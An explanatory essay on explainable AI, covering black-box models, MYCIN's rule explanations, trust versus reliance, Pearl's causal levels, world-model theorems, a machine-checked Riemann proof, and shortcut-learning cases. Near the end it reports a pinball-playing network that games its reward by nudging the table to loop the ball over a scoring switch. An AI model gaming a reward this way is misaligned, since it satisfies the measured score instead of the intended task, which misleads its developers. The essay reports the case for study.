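# Why explanations are sought from AI systems: trust, control and the limits of learning from correlations

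## What a black box is and what counts as explaining it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Interest in it grew quickly in the late 2010s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded a large programme on the subject and deep learning was spreading into medicine, lending and hiring. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. The resulting systems often perform very well, but their makers often cannot say why a system gave a particular answer. Such a system is usually called a black box, because people can see its inputs and outputs but not the reasons for the outputs. In this literature, an explanation is information that accompanies an output and is meant to show why the system produced it.

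Advocates hope that explanations will help people trust AI systems when they should, catch the systems' errors and correct unwanted behaviour. These hopes involve three questions that writers often treat as one: whether an explanation accurately describes the model, whether it increases people's trust, and whether it improves their decisions.

### How training produces a black box

A chest X-ray classifier can be a program that takes an image and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The image enters as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, its output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The units of the next layer do the same to the outputs of the first, and so on,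 until the last layer converts its total into a probability. The weights start out random, so the first probabilities the program returns are useless.

To train the network, developers collect images with known diagnoses and choose an error measure. A common one is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct diagnosis. If the patient has pneumonia and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.30, the error is 1.20; at 0.90 it would be 0.11. The training program uses calculus to find how fast the error rises or falls as each weight changes, then moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times over many images. People choose the images, the diagnoses, the layout of the network and the error measure, but nobody writes a rule such as "a white patch at the base of the lung suggests pneumonia".

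A trained network's contents need not be secret. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, several million of them for an ordinary X-ray network and many billions for a large language model. But a single weight shows only how strongly one unit feeds into another, and its effect on the answer depends on what all the other units do with the same image. The units also have no labels, and swapping two in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the printout but not the network's outputs. The outputs also stay the same if a unit's incoming weights and constant double while its outgoing weights halve, so even the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

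Smaller statistical models are easier to understand. A logistic regression that combines age, temperature and white-cell count has one weight for each, and a doctor can see whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that decision makers who rely on data analysis can understand such a model, convince the executives who must approve it and justify its results to shareholders and regulators, but that this is no longer possible with deep networks.

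### MYCIN, a program that could cite its rules

The demand for explanations is older than deep learning. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment using rules obtained from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes one of these, Rule 009: if the organism is gram-negative (as classified by a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

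A physician could question MYCIN while it ran. In one consultation, the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program printed Rule 037. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the program would use the rule to conclude that the organism probably belonged to a family of gut bacteria. The user typed WHY again and got Rule 003, which used the family to identify the organism. The user then typed HOW to see the source of the finding about oxygen, and the program printed Rule 027. When the user typed HOW for the staining result, the program replied that the user had entered it in answer to question 11.

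These replies came from a tree of goals that the program built as it ran, which recorded the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. Every rule combined items from a library of 60 building blocks, so the program could translate any rule into English by filling in templates. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the output. MYCIN's explanations were faithful almost by construction, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule in use.

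The explanation feature began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project. Its builders later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The chapter gives five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two fit poorly with the others, since persuading a doctor that a program is right differs from helping the doctor find out whether it is.

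MYCIN's explanations also ran out sooner than its builders expected. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes an attempt to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program held no record of that, and could only repeat the rule. Nor could it explain why it took up one hypothesis before another. Often the true answer was that it tried rules in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. (The physicians did not always do better: Clancey found that they very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct.)

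The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, have since distinguished two general problems. A model can be inscrutable, so that people need a sensible description of its rules, and it can also be nonintuitive, so that they need an account of why the rules are what they are. MYCIN could describe its rules but not give the reasons for them. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that current methods have the same gap, because they concentrate on describing the system when people subject to its decisions also need justifications.

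### The kinds of explanation

A neural network has no rule to print. As Meske, Bunde and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, such networks typically can neither declare the knowledge they contain nor explain their own reasoning, so researchers have to get at it indirectly. Many of their methods are post hoc, which means that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has given its output. Suppose the X-ray classifier has just returned a probability of 0.87 for pneumonia. The main kinds of explanation would look like this:

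- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image the scores usually appear as a heatmap, here perhaps a red area over the lower right lung.
- Similar examples are earlier X-rays that the model treats as close to this one, shown with their diagnoses.
- A counterfactual states what would have changed the answer. Had the white patch been as dark as the same area of the other lung, the probability would have fallen below 0.5.
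- A stand-in model, or surrogate, is a simpler model that researchers fit to the classifier's outputs and read in its place, for example a short decision tree that uses the brightness of each part of the lungs.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, such as "patchy opacity at the right base". A language model can write one after the answer is already settled.
- A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. A model that handles both images and text might describe the lungs, then the heart, and then conclude. Since the model takes its own earlier words as input, this text can affect the answer, which a rationale written afterwards cannot.
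- Mechanistic interpretability traces the internal parts that compute an output. A researcher might find a group of units that respond to white patches in the lung, switch them off, and see whether the pneumonia score drops.

These explanations provide different kinds of information. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence was, but not what it was. A red area over the lower lung could mean that the model responds to infected tissue or to a tube lying across it. A stand-in model may agree with the classifier on nearly every image but differ on the one that matters. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) warns that a written rationale that leaves out a biased factor can make a biased model seem unbiased.

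Another option is to replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. This is harder for the large general-purpose models now in wide use. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen (2026) call these models "undoubtedly black boxes" and ask what should be done if post hoc methods are not effective and interpretable models do not scale.

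### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) surveys the field and identifies four reasons for seeking explanations: to justify decisions, control systems, improve models and discover new knowledge.

Justification matters most to the person affected. A patient sent home by the classifier, or a loan applicant turned down by a bank's model, wants to know whether the decision was fair and how to contest it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that such people typically ask "Am I being treated fairly?" and what they could do differently next time. Control matters chiefly to the user, here the radiologist, who must decide whether to accept the 0.87. This is part of human oversight, which means noticing a system's errors and correcting or stopping it. The idea that explanation serves control has a long history in psychology. *Explanation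 in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control.

The developer wants to improve the classifier. If it fails on images from portable machines, an explanation can reveal this, and the developer can collect more of those images and train it again. The scientist hopes to discover a sign of disease that radiologists have missed but a model that predicts well has picked up. Meske and colleagues say only that explanations may point to unknown correlations, some of which may turn out to reflect causes.

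Purposes match groups of people only roughly. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, add two further groups, the deployers who decide to bring a system into a hospital or firm and the regulators who set the rules, and note that one person can belong to several groups. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality and accountability a regulator needs can conflict with the simplicity end users want or the trust-building managers look for. Calling an explanation good therefore makes little sense without saying who it is for and what purpose it serves.

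### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of confidence in a system, while reliance is what a person does with the system's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers have confused the two, and that this may be one reason why studies of explanations and trust disagree. They compare two experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and counted how often they followed the machine's prediction, which is a measure of reliance. It rose when people were shown heatmaps and examples. Cheng and colleagues instead gave people a questionnaire after showing them how an algorithm decided university admissions. Their participants understood the algorithm better but trusted it no more than before.

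Questionnaires suit trust because it is an attitude, which researchers cannot observe directly. To measure reliance, they can count how often people follow the advice, or compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A radiologist who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees the classifier's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of (60 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.5. Trust ratings do not always predict reliance. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance.

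Relying more on a system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose the classifier gives a yes-or-no diagnosis on 100 images and is right on 85, and two radiologists each follow it on 90 images and overrule it on ten. If the first overrules ten wrong diagnoses, 95 of the final diagnoses are right. If the second overrules ten correct ones, only 75 are right. The radiologists differ in error recovery, the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects and replaces with the right answer. The first recovered ten of the 15 errors and the second recovered none. Following the system when it is wrong is called overreliance, and the second radiologist did so 15 times.

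Finally, trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves trust, so it is a property of the system rather than the person. A persuasive explanation can raise a person's trust in a system without changing how trustworthy the system is. Langer and colleagues complain that the concept is still vague; the European Commission's expert group on AI listed three properties of trustworthy systems (lawful, ethical and robust) but offered no common definition.

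### From an explanation to a better outcome

The case for explanations as a safeguard depends on a chain of four claims. The first is that the explanation is faithful to the model, and the second is that the person who receives it understands it. The third is that this person's trust comes to match the system's reliability, high where the system is usually right and low where it often fails. The fourth is that, as a result, someone catches an error that would otherwise have been missed, or corrects the behaviour that caused it.

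Langer and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a method supplies information, the information improves understanding, and understanding helps people reach their goals. The setting affects each step. They also checked how much of this sequence researchers had tested. For the goal of well-matched trust, their 2021 table lists 67 publications that asserted a benefit without investigating it, two that found evidence of a benefit, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive results. For human control over a system, it lists nine untested assertions and two publications that tested for a benefit.

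Any of the four links can fail while the others hold. A rationale that cites an opacity in the lung may be clear and convincing but false if the classifier relied on the overall brightness of the film. A complete printout of the weights is perfectly faithful to the model but impossible to follow. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) find that explanatory systems often fail to give reasons that are both true to the model and understandable to people. People can also believe they understand how a system works when they do not. One way to check is to ask them to predict what the model will do with a new case.

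The third link failed in the admissions experiment, where comprehension rose but trust did not change. It isn't clear that trust should have risen, since better understanding of a bad model ought to lower it. The fourth link can fail when a radiologist knows that the classifier is unreliable on portable X-rays but, on a busy night, has no better diagnosis to offer. Developers face a similar problem. Langer and colleagues distinguish knowing whether a system has a desired property from the system actually having it. An explanation may reveal that a model is unfair, but the model stays unfair until someone changes it, which may require new data or a new design.

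A good outcome does not prove that an explanation was accurate, or that one was needed. A misleading heatmap might prompt a second look that happens to catch a mistake. A hospital can also learn how far to trust its classifier without any explanation, by comparing a year of outputs with confirmed diagnoses.

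## The argument that learning from correlations gives no insight into reasons

A hospital that compares its classifier's outputs with confirmed diagnoses learns how often the classifier is right, but not why. Some researchers doubt that a system trained on examples has any reasons for its outputs. The best-known version of this argument comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, describes three obstacles facing machine learning: its systems adapt poorly to new circumstances, cannot explain the reasons for their predictions, and do not understand cause and effect. He describes black boxes as "eroding users' trust and impeding diagnosis and repair", and maintains that causal models can overcome all three obstacles.

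### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, according to the information that an answer requires:

- Association is about what we see. The formula P(y | x) stands for the probability of y among cases where we observe x. A plain question at this level is "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?"
- Intervention is about what happens when we act. The formula P(y | do(x), z) stands for the probability of y if we set x ourselves and then observe z. A plain question is "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?"
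- Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise. The formula P(yₓ | x′, y′) stands for the probability that y would have occurred had x been the case, when in fact x′ and y′ occurred. A plain question is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

Information from a lower level cannot, in general, settle a question at a higher one. A shop's sales records show how much customers bought at past prices, but those prices were set under market conditions that may not hold now. The records alone therefore do not show what customers would do if the shop doubled its price tomorrow. The shop could run an experiment to find out, but experiments have limits too. A trial can show that aspirin shortens headaches on average, but it cannot replay one patient's headache without the tablet to show how long it would have lasted.

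*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Switching off gene A reduces the trait and switching off gene B does not affect it, but this difference does not show up in measurements of the undisturbed genes.

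"Why?" belongs to the counterfactual level because it usually concerns one event that has already happened. Asking whether aspirin stopped a person's headache means asking whether that headache would have continued without it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a numerical example. Suppose an outcome Y equals 3X + U, where U is a personal factor that averages zero. If someone has X = 2 and Y = 6.5, their U must be 0.5. If X had been 1 and U the same, their Y would have been 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. An experiment that set X to 1 for people in general would give an average Y of 3. The counterfactual answer differs because it includes this person's U, and calculating it requires the equation as well as the data.

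Pearl concludes that systems based only on associations cannot reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations. In his view, a system that optimises any property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, remains at the level of association. He therefore rejects the defence that deep learning does more than fit curves because developers take care to stop it from memorising quirks of the training data.

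Pearl (2018) made a broader claim in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writing that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if a country banned cigarettes. The 2019 article limits the claim to "most learning machines". It also exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition from the theoretical limits, on the grounds that interventions and counterfactuals matter less in those tasks. That exemption might seem to cover an X-ray classifier.

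### A scanner mark in three hospitals

In an invented example, Hospital A supplies 500 chest X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia, and its scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. Hospital B supplies another 500, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and its scanner leaves no mark. Developers train a classifier on all 1,000 images.

The classifier could learn the rule that a mark means ill and no mark means healthy. This rule is right for the 400 ill patients at A and the 400 healthy patients at B, or 80% of the total. Another rule relies on a real sign of disease in the lung, which appears in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. That rule is right 75% of the time.

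With the error measure from the previous section, −ln p, the mark gives an average error of 0.50 and the lung sign 0.56. Training lowers the error, so it favours the mark. A network could also use both cues, lowering the error to about 0.42 if the two are otherwise unrelated. But its yes-or-no answers would still match those of the mark rule, because in the training data a marked image without the lung sign has a 57% chance of showing an ill patient, and an unmarked image with the sign has only a 43% chance.

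The developers then test the classifier on fresh images from A and B, as good practice requires, and it scores 80% again. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that statistical theory guarantees performance on new data close to that in training only if there are enough examples for the complexity of the model and the new data come from the same source. Hospital C is a different source, since its scanner marks every image and 20% of its patients are ill.

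| Hospital | Patients who are ill | Images with a mark | Mark rule is right | Lung-sign rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 20% | 100% | 20% | 75% |

At hospital C, the rule based on the mark labels every patient as ill, so it is right for only the fifth of patients who are ill. The disease has not changed. The mark predicted illness in the training data because hospital A had both the scanner that leaves the mark and the sicker patients.

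We can state the difference exactly in Pearl's notation. In the training data, 80% of the marked images are of ill patients, so P(ill | mark) = 0.8. Suppose we instead pick one of the 1,000 images at random and draw the mark on it ourselves. Half of the patients are ill, and drawing the mark doesn't change whether a patient is ill, so P(ill | do(mark)) = 0.5.

The 0.5 depends partly on knowledge from outside the records. We would usually calculate it by taking the share of ill patients among marked images at each hospital and averaging the two shares, weighted by hospital size. Hospital B has no marked images, so one of the two shares is missing. We fill the gap using our knowledge that a mark on an image cannot cause pneumonia. If the "mark" column had instead recorded exposure to a contaminated ventilator, the same 1,000 rows could have been compatible with an answer of 0.8.

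Correlations are still useful for prediction. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that both of their genes remain good predictors as long as nobody interferes with them, and the mark likewise remains a good predictor at hospitals A and B. But predictions based on correlations can fail when the setting changes. Pearl treats this as a problem of robustness and argues that solving it in general requires a causal model of the environment, because we cannot tell from a change in the correlations which mechanism has changed.

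### What the model lacks and what people lack

The argument tends to merge two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the model lacks causal knowledge of the world. The mark rule, for example, contains nothing about where marks come from or what pneumonia does to a lung. The second is that people lack knowledge of the model, as when a radiologist cannot tell that a classifier is responding to the mark.

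The mark rule can be written as a short linear formula:

probability of illness = 0.2 + 0.6 × mark

Here "mark" is 1 if the image has a mark and 0 otherwise. The formula is purely correlational and completely transparent. A radiologist who reads it will see at once what the classifier does and why it is a bad idea. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was also easy to read, but it came with no record of the medical reason for it.

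The reverse case is a large network trained to imitate an accurate simulation of lung disease. It could correctly predict what a treatment would do to a particular patient, and so would have causal knowledge in any useful sense. But its millions of weights would be as hard to read as those of any other network.

Causal questions about the model are also much easier to answer than causal questions about patients. To find out whether the mark made a classifier label an image "ill", a researcher can erase the mark and run the program again. If the answer changes to "healthy", the mark made the difference. Because a program can process the same image twice with everything else held fixed, this tests a counterfactual about a single case, which no medical trial can do. People can therefore explain why a model gave an answer even if the model contains no information about why the patient is ill.

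The two claims also matter for different purposes. Repairing the model depends mainly on what people know about it, since developers who discover the mark's role can crop the mark out and train again. Good performance at hospital C depends on what the model has learned about the world, whether or not anyone can interpret what it has learned.

### Whether training can produce causal knowledge

Pearl holds that causal questions need a language beyond ordinary statistics, including the do-operator. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, reply that ordinary probability is enough, and they show this with an example about aspirin. In their model, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer. Average headache length therefore rises with the dose even if the drug has no effect, so simply comparing people who took different doses makes aspirin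 look harmful.

They solve this by writing one probability model that covers two worlds. In the observed world, people choose their own dose. In the hypothetical world, someone assigns the dose regardless of how bad the headache is. The model links the worlds by explicitly assuming that headaches are equally severe in both, and that the body responds the same way to a given dose for a headache of given severity. With these assumptions, standard probability is enough to predict what happens in the hypothetical world. In their equations, the expected length of a headache there is proportional to t^(−c), where t is the assigned dose and c is the strength of the drug. If c is 1, doubling the dose halves the expected length.

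Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard their disagreement with Pearl as mostly about words, since he uses "statistical" for methods that only describe associations among observed variables. They show that probability can be used to express and answer causal questions once someone supplies the right assumptions. They agree that a naive prediction from the observed data gives the wrong answer. They do not show that a neural network, such as a language model, will arrive at suitable assumptions in training.

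Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider a system that sees part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable or shifting another, and tells the system what has changed. Richens and Everitt proved that if the system still makes the best possible decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, including variables it never sees.

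The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose, in the X-ray example, that researchers can set the share of patients who are ill, and announce it each time. For an image that has the lung sign, the best answer switches from "healthy" to "ill" when the share passes 25%, because at that point ill patients with the sign (75% of 25%) are as common as healthy patients with it (25% of 75%). An observer who sees only the switch can work out that the sign is three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. With enough such switches, the observer can recover the whole causal model.

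Real systems are imperfect, so Richens and Everitt extended the theorem to systems that score slightly below the best possible. The reconstruction is then approximate and may miss weak causal links. For small shortfalls in score, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also showed the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can find good decisions after such changes.

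The assumptions are strong, however. The system must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decisions must not affect the environment, so the result covers diagnosis but not treatment. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, and the result can fail in rare, finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to decisions that do affect the environment.

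The classifier that relies on the mark fails at hospital C, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary training will produce a robust system. Richens and Everitt say that when the training data leave a causal model undetermined, a system can neither learn that model nor cope with the changes. Their view is largely consistent with Pearl's. Both hold that a system needs causal knowledge to remain reliable when conditions change, but Richens and Everitt leave open the possibility that a network acquires it without anyone building it in.

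Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about systems that pursue goals. Here the system acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to it. The chances of moving from one state to another never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The goals consist of up to n steps in order. If the system's chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, then its choices reveal the probability P of each move between states, with an error of at most

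√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a move with a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of up to 51 steps, and at most about 0.05 with goals of up to 201 steps. A system that succeeds at long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about how its environment behaves. This information can be extracted by offering the system a choice between two incompatible goals, because a competent system will pursue the one it is more likely to achieve.

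In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities well on average, even though the system failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. But the result does not extend to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed one that performs perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem therefore does not cover an X-ray classifier, which gives one answer per image and takes no further steps.

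A model that predicts what follows an action does not necessarily contain every causal relation. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features that always appear together at each moment. A system can reach all its goals without information about which one affects the other. They also caution that the theorem proves only that a world model is present in the system's choices, not that the system uses it to plan.

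Neither theorem shows what current language models have learned. Applying them would require showing that a model makes nearly optimal decisions under the full range of changes, or that it reaches goals that take many steps in a simple and fully visible world, unlike real conversations and workplaces. Richens and Everitt note that language models score very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers dispute whether they really reason causally.

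A smaller model provides more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT-type network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered position, even for positions unlike any in the training data. A system that had learned only surface patterns in lists of moves would not have behaved this way.

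Language models also differ from the X-ray classifier in their training data, which includes reports of clinical trials and other experiments, along with people's explanations of how things work. Such text contains information about interventions, so Pearl's limit on passive observation doesn't straightforwardly apply. A model that has read that scanners put marks on images could use this fact to answer the question about drawing a mark. Testing would show whether a particular model does so reliably.

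If "only fitting curves" means that a system can only repeat or blend the patterns in its training data, the description is false of systems that can help to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann formulated this hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the release also proved the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions.

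The proof does not refute Pearl's narrower claim about data. A mathematical conclusion follows from axioms that are available in full, and no hidden cause or new hospital can change it. But the 1,000 X-ray records do not determine whether the answer is 0.5 or 0.8, and better reasoning about the same records cannot change that. Better reasoning does help a system use knowledge from elsewhere.

### Reliability in place of explanation

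A hospital might have good grounds to use a model even if the model has no causal knowledge and nobody can explain it. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. Because the drugs helped patients, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and used lithium to stabilise mood though how it works is still uncertain.

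London adds that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent the disease from returning, and only clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. If a black box diagnoses patients more accurately than a simpler model, choosing the simpler one means missing illnesses. London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect some other benefit in return.

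The opinion article *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* recounts a similar choice between two spaceships, posed in 2018 by Cassie Kozyrkov, then chief decision scientist at Google. The first comes with exact equations for how it flies but has never left the ground. Nobody knows how the second one flies, but it has passed extensive tests and flown successfully for years. Many people would presumably board the second.

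The obvious reply is that tests measure reliability only under the conditions tested. The spaceship's record covers only the routes it has flown, and the mark rule really was 80% accurate before it was used at hospital C. A radiologist who learned from an explanation that the classifier relied on the mark, and who knew that hospital C's scanner marked every image, could have predicted the failure before it harmed any patients.

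London largely accepts the point about conditions. He wants hospitals to use such systems only for the specific tasks on which tests have confirmed their accuracy. He also wants developers to test the systems on data from varied settings to find where they fail, and to compare them with current practice in trials that measure effects on patients. A test at hospital C would have exposed the mark rule as surely as an explanation would. But when there are too many possible changes to test them all, a faithful explanation can suggest which test to run.

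The comparison with drugs also has a gap, because drug trials and accuracy tests belong to different levels in Pearl's scheme. A randomised drug trial is an intervention, in which researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then see who gets better. An accuracy test is only an observation of how often a classifier's answers agree with known diagnoses. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors use the classifier with patients whose doctors do not.

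Hatherley and colleagues make this gap central to their reply. An accurate output helps patients only if a doctor interprets it and acts on it. People often reject an algorithm's good advice after seeing it make a small mistake, and Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that this happens more when the algorithm seems opaque. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use well might therefore help patients more than a more accurate one that doctors ignore or misuse.

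The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that it is often unnecessary to choose between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes on many problems, particularly where the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. If she is right, London's conclusion still holds where black boxes are more accurate, but there are fewer such cases than he supposes.

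Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models and have little faith in post hoc explanations, which they describe as approximate, incomplete and possibly unfaithful. Their case also rests on a prediction that doctors will make better use of what they understand, which only experiments with doctors can confirm. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability.

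### A proof that a computer could check

People who lack an explanation can sometimes check the output itself instead of relying on past reliability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that Alpöge published only a four-page note and code, not an ordinary paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read in a reasonable time, but it was written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

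Nobody had to. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct one day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- The statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported after trying it.
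- The code proved that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- Every step was valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof relied on no other unproved assumptions. A separately written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest and found no errors.

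None of these checks involved Claude's weights, its training data or its reasons for trying one approach over another. The proof would be just as strong if Claude had found a step by luck or through some odd correlation. The checkers also established that this particular proof was right, whereas a hospital that relies on a good track record infers that a result is probably right because earlier ones were.

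This was possible because mathematicians could state exactly, in advance, what would count as success. People still had to make sure that the statement matched what they meant, since a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would also have passed the step-by-step check. No comparable program can take an X-ray and the answer "pneumonia" and certify that the patient has it, and the doctor may have to act before further tests or the course of the illness settle the matter. Decisions about loans or job applicants are even harder to check, because people disagree about what a correct decision would be.

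The checks showed that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also wanted a readable account of why, which the checks did not provide. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had produced a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide covers the mathematics but not how Claude found the proof. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written.

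## Cases of models that relied on the wrong cues or behaved unexpectedly

The scanner mark in the previous section was a made-up example, but researchers have found many real systems with the same weakness. These systems rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In several of these cases, something other than an explanation exposed the fault, although advocates of explainable AI often cite such cases as proof that explanations are needed.

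### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on the same public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very well in test photographs from that collection.

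The researchers used a feature-attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation to see what the classifiers relied on. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, and a heatmap shows each pixel's share.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source. Nobody had noticed this pattern because people rarely look through a whole collection of that size.

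Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's barely moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Here an explanation exposed the fault, and the edits confirmed the explanation. The researchers suggest using such findings to improve the model or the data.

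The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the edges of the others, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The network used this border as a cue for aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups and those for aeroplanes formed unusually distinct ones. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's answers.

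They also examined a network that played a video pinball game better than people do. As training went on, its heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers. The reason, found by watching the games, was that the network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game, but the simulated one allowed it. The problem could not be seen from the score, which was all that the training had rewarded.

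### A husky classifier built to fail

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, to find out whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

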